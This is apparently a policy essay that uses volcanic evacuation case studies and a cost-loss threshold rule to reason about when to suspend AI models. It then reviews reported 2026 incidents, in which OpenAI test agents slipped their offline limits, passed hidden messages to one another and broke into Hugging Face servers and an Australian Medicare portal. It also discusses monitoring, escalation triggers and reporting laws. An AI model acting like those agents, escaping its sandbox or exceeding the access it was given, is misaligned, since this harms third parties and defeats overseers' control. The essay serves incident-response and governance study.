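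The feared eruption never came, and the report of fresh glass was wrong. The evacuation lasted four to six months. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, cite an estimate that it cost 60% of the island's annual GDP per head, not counting livestock or uninsured belongings.

Whether the rule would have supported the order depends on how many people an eruption would have killed. Suppose the 60% is a cost per evacuee, and a life is worth 25 years of GDP per head, as in the Vesuvius calculation. The threshold is then 24% if a tenth of the evacuees would otherwise have died, and about 5% if half would have. Tomblin's 12.5% lies between the two. Hincks and colleagues later asked experts to assess the evidence available on 31 August 1976, and estimated the chance of a magmatic eruption at about 40%,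 above both thresholds. They concluded that a formal analysis could have supported the evacuation. The experts knew that no such eruption had followed, but this is more likely to have lowered their estimates than raised them.

The prefect seems to have had more to fear from a disaster than from a false alarm. The president had told the prefect to accept no risk, which in effect set the threshold for ordering an evacuation at zero. People in the region also remembered the 1902 eruption on Martinique, the deadliest of the 20th century. Much of the economic loss fell on the residents of Basse-Terre, the capital of Guadeloupe. The government already planned to move the town's banana port, and the evacuation strengthened the case for the move. According to Komorowski and colleagues, many people still believe that the authorities exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

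Ending the evacuation was also risky for the prefect. By late September, two laboratories had found no sign of new magma in the ash or gas they analysed, but leading scientists were still quarrelling in public. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) describes how the dispute discredited the scientists and led the authorities to ask for an international panel. In November the panel endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that people go home. An official who lifts an order takes the blame if disaster follows, and an outside panel can share that blame. A regulator that has suspended an AI model may likewise keep it suspended longer than the evidence requires.

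### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, showed signs of unrest from late 1984. Tomblin, by then working for the United Nations, inspected it in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an emergency plan. The country's geological institute, INGEOMINAS, noted that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. In October it reported that an eruption would certainly cause catastrophic mudflows, and its map showed them covering the whole town of Armero.

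The National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* reports that Colombia's Congress criticised INGEOMINAS and the civil defence agency for possibly scaring the public. The council's researchers found no evidence that the warnings had frightened people. The Bogotá Post's *Colombia marks 40 years since deadliest volcano eruption in a century* reports that Armero's mayor asked the provincial governor to destroy a natural dam above the town, but the governor refused for lack of funds.

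At about 3 p.m. on 13 November, the volcano sent up a column of ash. INGEOMINAS's regional director recommended preparing to evacuate, and a regional emergency committee met from 5 until 7 p.m. Red Cross officials in the provincial capital reportedly radioed an evacuation order to their Armero office at about 7:30. But the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) found no reports of a systematic effort to warn the town's residents. Some accounts describe a priest and radio announcers urging calm.

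The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. At about 9:45 the regional civil defence director tried to radio Armero to order an evacuation but couldn't get through. The mud arrived after 11. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. The mayor, who reportedly expected the mud to move slowly, was telling someone over his radio that he saw little danger when the mud swept him away. About 23,000 people died, more than 20,000 of them in Armero.

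*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) concluded that the government was "not willing to bear the economic or political costs of early evacuation" or of a false alarm. The evidence on the day was also less clear than it looks now. Jeffrey Marso, a US geologist interviewed in *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars* (Augliere, 2016), says instruments gave no clear sign in the hours after the afternoon explosion that a bigger one was coming. The town of Armero had also lost power, which made it harder to reach people there.

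Even so, by this rule, evacuation was justified much earlier. About 70% of Armero's residents died, so with the Vesuvius figures the threshold for a three-month evacuation is 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. If the 25% chance of an eruption was spread evenly over a year, the chance in any three months was about 6%, well above that threshold. A single night on high ground would have cost far less than three months away, so on the same assumptions its threshold is about 1 in 6,000. The chance of an eruption was surely higher than that once ash was falling on the town.

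That calculation assumes that people would have gone. The National Research Council thought that people would not have walked out into darkness and rain if asked to for an unspecified reason before anyone had seen the mudflows. Officials would have had to explain the danger in the weeks beforehand, which was what Congress had criticised. Officials were due to discuss how to pass a warning to Armero's residents on 15 November, two days after the mudflows struck.

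### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

Officials can face anger even when they don't ask anyone to leave. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) was preparing a notice, the lowest of its three levels of volcano warning, for the area around Mammoth Lakes, a Californian ski resort. Earthquakes had become frequent there and the ground was rising. Residents learned of the danger from a newspaper headline just before a holiday weekend.

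They were furious, and grew angrier as months passed without an eruption. The Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022) reports that scientists found threatening messages in their cars and that restaurants put up signs saying geologists were not welcome. An estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car.

Residents blamed the notice for heavy losses, and the article says tourism plummeted. But *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* found that the notices had no effect on recreational visits, although they did affect investment, and homeowners believed their houses had lost value. Peers, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts*, compared the area with a Colorado ski town that has no volcano. They linked the alerts to lower house prices in 1982–83 and 1991–97, but found that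 alerts were poor predictors of long-term economic trends. The harm was therefore probably real but smaller than residents thought. Residents still had good reason to resent the notice, because the US government gives little or no help to people who lose money from an alert without an eruption.

In January 1983 another swarm of earthquakes brought scientists close to raising the warning to the second level. The following year, the USGS abolished the three warning levels and announced that an eruption was not an immediate threat. Earthquakes had become less frequent by then, but the agency's leaders changed the system without consulting the scientists who studied the area. Gary Flynn, a local politician quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, had lobbied the agency with calls and letters, but its director said that critical letters had not swayed him. Flynn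 also took credit for the name of a new escape road, which was identified on its sign only as the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop".

### What the official stands to lose

The cost-loss rule counts what society loses, but officials also consider how the decision will affect them personally. Suppose a mayor expects blame only if she gives a needless order or fails to order an evacuation before a disaster. If both would hurt her equally, she will wait until a disaster is more likely than not. She will act at a 2% chance only if blame for a missed disaster would hurt her at least 49 times as much as blame for a needless order.

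In Guadeloupe, the president's demand made missing a disaster a greater career risk than raising a false alarm. In Colombia, Congress criticised the warnings before anyone knew whether they were right. At Mammoth Lakes, the USGS risked blame from residents for falling house prices, but not for a disaster, since none had happened.

Failing to warn can also bring severe blame. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in central Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public adequately. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. The prospect of prosecution might make officials quicker to warn, but it could also make scientists unwilling to advise them.

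These cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often officials hesitate. They are better evidence of what leads officials to act or hesitate. By contrast, Marzocchi and Woo cite Tungurahua in 1999, where volcanologists chose to give an early alert and accept some loss of credibility.

If AI regulators respond to the same pressures, they will act sooner when the public has just seen a similar product do harm, when the suspension is short, and when the people it hurts have little influence over them. Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT in 2023 fits the last two conditions, since OpenAI is an American company and most Italian users could manage without ChatGPT. A regulator will probably be slower to suspend a model that thousands of local firms depend on, even if the danger is the same.

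### Applying the rule to AI

The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented example.

| Assumption | C | L | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100 million | $10 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Users have a rehearsed substitute | $10 million | $10 billion | 50% | 0.2% |
| Rivals keep running similar models | $100 million | $10 billion | 5% | 20% |
| The developer decides, and expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm | $100 million | $1 billion | 50% | 20% |
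| The disaster could destroy civilisation | $100 million | $1,000 trillion | 50% | 1 in 5 million |

**The chance of disaster.** Experts disagree about p far more for AI than for volcanoes, which have a record of past eruptions. The disagreement matters only if their estimates fall on both sides of the 2% threshold. If one expert says 5% and another says 30%, the regulator should suspend the model either way. If one says 0.1% and another says 10%, and the regulator trusts them equally, the average is about 5%, so it should still suspend the model. At Mammoth Lakes, scientists who didn't work for the ski resort assessed the danger, but an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own model and can keep everyone's estimates low by investigating slowly.

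If a disaster could end civilisation, the rule would justify a $100 million suspension for almost any chance of it. Taken literally, it would require regulators to suspend nearly every capable model indefinitely, much as a demand for zero risk would keep everyone off a volcano permanently. Some people who fear human extinction would accept that conclusion. But an indefinite halt would cost far more than $100 million and might delay medical treatments that save lives. Tiny probabilities are also mostly guesswork, so a threshold of 1 in 5 million can't separate a serious warning from a far-fetched one. The rule is more useful for comparing ways of reducing an extreme risk than for deciding when a risk is small enough to ignore.

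For a faulty diagnostic tool, e is high. For a race like the one Tan models, e is close to zero if one developer stops and its rivals don't. An agreement that raised e from 5% to 50% would cut the threshold to a tenth. A government that wants to act on weak evidence should therefore negotiate such an agreement before it needs one.

**Ownership.** A developer that suspends its own model bears most of the cost but may pay for little of the harm it prevents. With the figures in the table, it would wait until the chance of disaster reached 20%, while society would want it to act at 2%. Full liability would close the gap only if the company could afford to pay for the harm, which no company could do for the worst disasters. The threat to its reputation might make it act sooner. Even so, a forecaster should expect a developer to act quickly on a fault that harms its own customers but slowly on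 one that mainly endangers other people.

### Whether the formula gives false precision

Critics can fairly say that the rule turns guesses into a number that looks scientific. The Vesuvius threshold relies on the price of one relocation scheme and a rough estimate of how much land a flow would cover. If an evacuation would save 20% of residents rather than 10%, the threshold halves.

The AI figures are much less certain. If L could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, and e anywhere from 10% to 90%, the threshold for a $100 million suspension ranges from about 0.1% to 100%. That range would justify almost any decision, so whoever chooses the inputs can present a political judgement as arithmetic. A single total also doesn't show who bears the cost, which mattered a great deal to the people of Basse-Terre. And a number can make an official sound surer than the evidence allows, as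 when Guadeloupe's prefect spoke of 1 in 10,000.

An official who refuses to set a threshold still acts on an implicit one. In the original example, a regulator who leaves the model running at a 5% chance of disaster is acting as if the suspension would cost more than $250 million, or the disaster would cost less than $4 billion. If the regulator believes either of those things, they should have to say so. Colombia's officials never announced how likely an eruption had to be before they would evacuate Armero, but by waiting they accepted the risk on behalf of its residents.

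Marzocchi and Woo also argue that officials can agree on the rule before a crisis, when nobody is yet angry or losing money. If an evacuation then proves needless, an inquiry can see how they reached the decision. That would protect officials from some of the blame that makes them wait.

The reply is right that no official can avoid having a threshold, but the inputs are still poorly known. A sensible compromise is to publish a range for the threshold and the reasons for it. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) proposes guidelines that allow for uncertainty in both the probability of an earthquake and the ratio of averted loss to cost. A regulator could suspend a model when the estimated chance of disaster is above the whole range, leave it running when the chance is below, and use judgement in between. We don't know whether officials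 would keep to such a rule under pressure. Nobody had agreed on one beforehand at Guadeloupe, Ruiz or Mammoth Lakes.

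## Checking the predictions against the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents became public in the second half of 2026, so we can compare what people did with what evacuation research suggests they would do. This is a weak test, because anyone making the predictions in December 2026 already knows about the incidents. It can still show where the comparison with disasters fails.

### The Hugging Face breach

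In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the AI agents running on them were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to get online and leave each other messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July the company tested one of these models, along with the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, on very difficult hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than in the versions its customers use. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

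*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July the company announced that its own models were the source. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found the agents had got into four other services.

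The prediction that firms will wait for the developer to confirm a fault did not hold for Hugging Face, which could see the intruder in its own systems, much as a household can see the flames. The prediction should apply only to firms that can't observe the harm themselves.

OpenAI had several chances to stop sooner. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, removed some of the agents' access and resumed testing.

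This could be the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI explains the July decision differently, saying that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' messages. If so, the July decision reflected a failure to pass on a warning. But that doesn't explain why responders let the test run on 27 June after they had traced the alert to those messages.

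### The Australian Medicare breach

OpenAI took much longer to report a breach in Australia. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

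OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. OpenAI therefore accounted for about 83 days of the 92-day delay.

This fits the prediction that a developer's delay adds to everyone else's. It also suggests that the scan-reading example was optimistic in having the developer establish the cause in four days. Some of the delay was hard to avoid, because OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of agent runs. The 29 days between recording the breach and reporting it are harder to excuse.

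Services Australia responded slowly for the same reasons many households do. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed for almost 36 hours. Staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday. This checking resembles milling, except that staff began securing the portal before they finished checking.

### More incidents, or more reports of them

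OpenAI then disclosed a series of incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the batch released on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure process. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers another batch in October. OpenAI rated two of those four as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

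By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The run of announcements in September and October therefore came from the company looking harder at what its agents had already done, and doesn't show that the agents were getting worse in those months. The same caution applies to the tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

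### What Americans thought

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best comparison of opinion before and after the Hugging Face breach. In results published on 30 September, 53% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since its poll of 30 March.

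The question may not be a sensitive test, though. Most people have never dealt with Hugging Face, and someone could find the breach alarming without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse. More than half of adults expected more harm than good, and the poll can't show whether people who were already worried became more so.

Reuters/Ipsos polls suggest a small rise in concern, though it could easily be due to chance. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the polls began asking the question in March, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points,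 which is larger than the 3-point rise.

Both of those polls also came after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so they can help show whether concern grew as the story developed, but not how much of that concern the breach caused.

Other results show how worried people were by September but not whether they had become more worried:

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
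- In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
- In a CBS poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that they wanted to slow development, not stop it.

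The polls consistently found support for slowing AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Slowing down was the most popular of Quinnipiac's four options for the pace of development, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development.

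These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and hurricane research shows that stated intentions can differ from behaviour. The Quinnipiac question about standards did mention one drawback, slower development, but most respondents might not expect it to affect them.

Even a clear rise in concern would have been hard to attribute to the breach, because people were also following other AI news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. An Anthropic researcher had left his job that month over fears that AI could threaten humanity. Data centres had become an issue in the November midterm campaign, and in the AP-NORC poll about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

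### What people took the breach to mean

Experts disagreed about how to interpret the breach. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok but had cheated at the task OpenAI gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description because the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He also thought OpenAI was lucky that the agents had attacked another AI company and not ordinary people. Calling this luck frames the breach as a disaster that almost happened, an interpretation that led people in the near-miss experiments to take more precautions.

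Others thought that talk of rogue AI understated OpenAI's responsibility. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools points out that people at the company had decided to switch off safeguards. The public may also be more inclined to blame people. After two months of news about AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about agents acting on their own.

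OpenAI said the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot, though it might have been expected to reassure people that its safeguards had eventually worked. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, which made reassurance harder. OpenAI also stressed that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same, which makes the breach look less like one company's failure.

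Hugging Face, the company with the best view of the attack, had used a Chinese model to fight it off. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need wide access, within hours or even minutes, to models nearly as capable as the attackers'. This is the "stay and defend" response. It also suits the business of Hugging Face, which promotes open-source AI.

### Whether people used AI less

Nobody told the public to stop using ChatGPT, and users had no sign of trouble, since OpenAI reported that the breach had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked. A hurricane researcher wouldn't calculate a response rate for a town whose residents had received no warning and could see no storm.

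The polls don't show whether people used AI less after July. Rival chatbots would be a poor comparison group for measuring a change in ChatGPT's daily user numbers after 21 July, because Anthropic and Meta announced within weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests. If the news put people off AI in general, use of every chatbot would fall, and comparing them wouldn't show the decline.

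### What AI companies did

OpenAI did much more than its users. It locked away the research model that had led the intrusion and paused reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold and had delayed releasing a new model, Astra. According to Forlini, it had also used 3 million hours of computer-chip time on the investigation, worth perhaps $4 million to $15 million.

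OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping a test. On 27 June, staff had kept the test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors after studying this breach, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

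OpenAI slowed down with no guarantee that its competitors would. This fits an exception in Tan's model of a race, for costs that fall only on the company that acts unsafely. OpenAI faced costs of that kind. Forlini notes that hacking another company is a felony when a human does it, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its handling of the breach could affect the share price.

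OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards partly to the breach and partly to what Astra could do, so some of the delay might have happened without the breach.

The slowdown was temporary. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models a second time in September. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second in the Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). This resembles the prediction for governments that a short suspension is much easier to get than an open-ended halt.

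The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three cases of its agents doing something similar. Evacuation research would suggest that seeing OpenAI act made it easier for Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic may also have preferred to disclose the cases before somebody else did.

Many people in the industry wanted to go further. A letter from AI company employees about slowing down came out a week after OpenAI's announcement. The breach could have encouraged some of them to sign, but the letter was probably being prepared before 21 July. In September, company leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

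### What governments did

Much of the official response in the United States was voluntary. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). According to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those dates pass, the accord is evidence only of what the companies have promised.

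Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. That fits the prediction that governments will wait for each other when a remedy would put their own companies at a disadvantage.

In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The subpoena legally requires OpenAI to hand over information, but it does not itself reduce the danger. Nonprofits went further in November, filing a lawsuit that asks a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The court has yet to decide.

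The American laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents can't count as a response to the breach. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York passed its own before the breach, although it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Members of Congress were also already considering new rules. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, published in Transformer before the breach, reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to make companies test their most capable models. If Congress passes such a bill in 2027, supporters will probably credit the breach, even though work on the bill began earlier.

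The Australian government reacted more strongly. It commissioned a review in September, accepted all 18 recommendations in November and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government planned "significant penalties". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

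Some of the commitments are weaker than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory. The government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) and The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) both report that the Australian government was already taking a harder line on AI before the Medicare breach. The breach probably made new rules easier to justify and may have brought them forward.

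Australia's response fits the prediction that officials act sooner when the people who would lose from the action have little influence over them. OpenAI is a foreign company in Australia, whereas the most capable AI developers in the United States are large domestic businesses. But the Australian government was also a victim, which is a simpler explanation for its response. Comparing Australia with another country that has no major AI developer and suffered no breach would help separate the two explanations.

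None of these steps forced a developer to suspend a model. OpenAI paused its training by choice.

### How typical the response was

Two famous breaches at one company are weak evidence of how institutions usually respond. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to analyze articles from an incident database, and it identified a response in about 71% of the reported incidents. Responding was therefore common, though the scale of OpenAI's reaction was unusual. The other 29% of articles mentioned no response, but many were probably published before anyone had time to act, since the study usually used the first article linked to each incident.

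Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish between changes that an organisation makes voluntarily and those that a court or regulator imposes. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's training pause and new alert rule belong to the first group and Alabama's subpoena to the second. The study can't show which kind works better, because it records reported responses and not their effects.

Popchanovska and colleagues had a second language model check 375 of the extracted responses against the original articles, and 86.7% were accurate. Most of the errors left out the article's caution or its attribution of a claim, which is a reason to be careful with news about government plans. Recording Australia's promise to consider mandatory reporting as a new reporting rule, for example, would be the same mistake.

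### Which predictions held

The predictions most clearly confirmed are about developers and officials, whose actions leave dated records. Most of the predictions about ordinary people can't be settled yet, because nobody gave the public an instruction and the polls measured opinions rather than behavior. The polls offer little evidence for the view, which Krueger's post supports, that fairly harmless incidents spread public concern, although the breach may have alarmed people inside the industry.

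| Prediction | What happened in 2026 | What else could explain it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's delay adds to everyone else's. | OpenAI accounted for about 83 of the 92 days before news of the Medicare breach reached the prime minister's office. | OpenAI had billions of agent runs to review. | Held |
| Firms wait for the developer before they act. | Hugging Face contained and disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its models. | Hugging Face could see the intruder itself. | Failed for a direct victim |
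| A developer gives a reassuring account of a contained incident. | OpenAI called the breach a warning shot. | Hugging Face had already made the attack public. | Failed |
| Institutions copy others like them. | Anthropic searched its records and disclosed similar cases. | It may have feared that someone else would disclose them first. | Held, in one case |
| Competition keeps a developer from slowing down alone. | OpenAI paused some training and delayed Astra. | It faced legal risks and a planned share sale, and had separate concerns about Astra. | Failed for a short pause, untested for a long one |
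| A temporary suspension is easier to get than an open-ended halt. | OpenAI's pauses were temporary, and no halt followed. | Only a few months have passed. | Held so far |
| Governments act sooner when those who bear the cost have little influence over them. | Australia planned a regulator and a law, while the White House relied on voluntary commitments. | Australia was a victim and was already taking a harder line. | Cannot yet be judged |
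| Fairly harmless incidents spread public concern. | Quinnipiac's result barely changed, and the Reuters/Ipsos rise was within the margin of error. | Concern was already high. Industry warnings and the midterm campaign could also have affected it. | Little support so far |
| A contained incident makes people slightly less likely to act on the next warning. | Polls asked about opinions, not responses to a new warning. | Industry warnings could hide a small fall. | Cannot yet be judged |
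| Most users carry on until someone tells them to stop or switches the product off. | Nobody told users to stop, and the polls don't show whether they used AI less. | Users saw no sign of trouble. | Cannot yet be judged |

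## Writing an incident response plan from these findings

Nobody had to tell the public to stop using a product during the AI incidents of 2026, but a regulator can't assume the next incident will be as easy to handle. Before then, it has to agree on triggers, which are conditions that set off specified protective actions, such as suspending a model. It also has to decide what to monitor, who may order each action, what to put in the first message, who bears the cost, what users should do in the meantime and when normal service may resume.

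Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written extensively about preventing a loss of control over AI but very little about responding to one, and proposes a framework for containing the uncontrolled system and making infrastructure more resilient. The other main proposals also concentrate on developers and governments. They mostly leave out what users will do, which is where evacuation research is most useful.

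### What to monitor and when to act

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues find that detecting a loss of control relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks, and that there is no clear threshold for when it should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared detection criteria, well-defined escalation rules that developers practise regularly, and fast containment measures. Their main recommendations are for governments, developers and researchers, and none covers how users would respond.

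A regulator can monitor a developer's logs, reports from users, or a random sample of the system's work. Developers have a motive to play down what their logs show, and users report less as they get used to a fault. Sampling costs money and finds only the kinds of fault someone thought to look for. Combining at least two of these, run by different people, is safest. If hospitals report on a fixed schedule, as the volunteers around Tungurahua did, the regulator can notice when a report is missing.

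The regulator then has to choose triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by severity. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern across different uses, Level 4 measurable harm or evidence that a system is strategically concealing something, and Level 5 a breakdown of the means of control. A regulator could attach an action to each level, such as extra checks at Level 2, a warning to users at Level 3 and suspension at Level 4. But if the harm would be irreversible, the regulator should suspend the system sooner.

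Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a more detailed set of rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls outside the rules' scope. Three kinds of event then go straight to the highest response, even without confirmed harm. These are AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. For anything else, assessors ask:

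- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe
- whether it is spreading across borders
- whether it did permanent damage with effects in other countries
- whether a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems share.

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

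Gomez and colleagues applied the rules to ten real incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Grouping related incidents proved important. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might score low for severity, but together they were severe. They criticise the EU's AI Act and California's law for assessing incidents one at a time.

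Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by measuring the normal rate and acting when it rises abnormally. This is practical, but it would treat today's level of harm as acceptable. A regulator that adopts this approach should also set a fixed ceiling, so that gradual increases in harm don't come to be accepted as normal.

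Asking about AI's role first is also risky. The rules excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That may be sensible for deciding whether governments should coordinate, but hospitals sometimes need to stop using a tool before anyone knows why it is failing. None of the 27 factors that Gomez and colleagues considered for their rules concerned how the public would respond.

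Officials should agree on a trigger beforehand, whichever one they choose. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Without clear triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it.

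### Reporting deadlines and the speed of real incidents

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to report serious incidents.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
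| EU Code of Practice | Varies with the harm, for example five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York uses the same threshold, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European code is voluntary, but that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow it to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, which it defines by how people use them.

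These laws mostly cover incidents that have already done harm. California requires a report if death or injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. It also requires one if a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Without actual harm, an incident is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so California's law would have covered it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

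The deadlines would have made no difference in that breach. Agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July 2026 and had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers two days later. The delay came before OpenAI discovered its role, which it announced the next day, well within even a 72-hour limit.

A deadline could have helped more in Australia, where OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it. A 15-day limit would have cut that delay by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit by 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The American laws probably wouldn't have applied, since nobody was hurt, and they require reports to state offices, not to a foreign victim.

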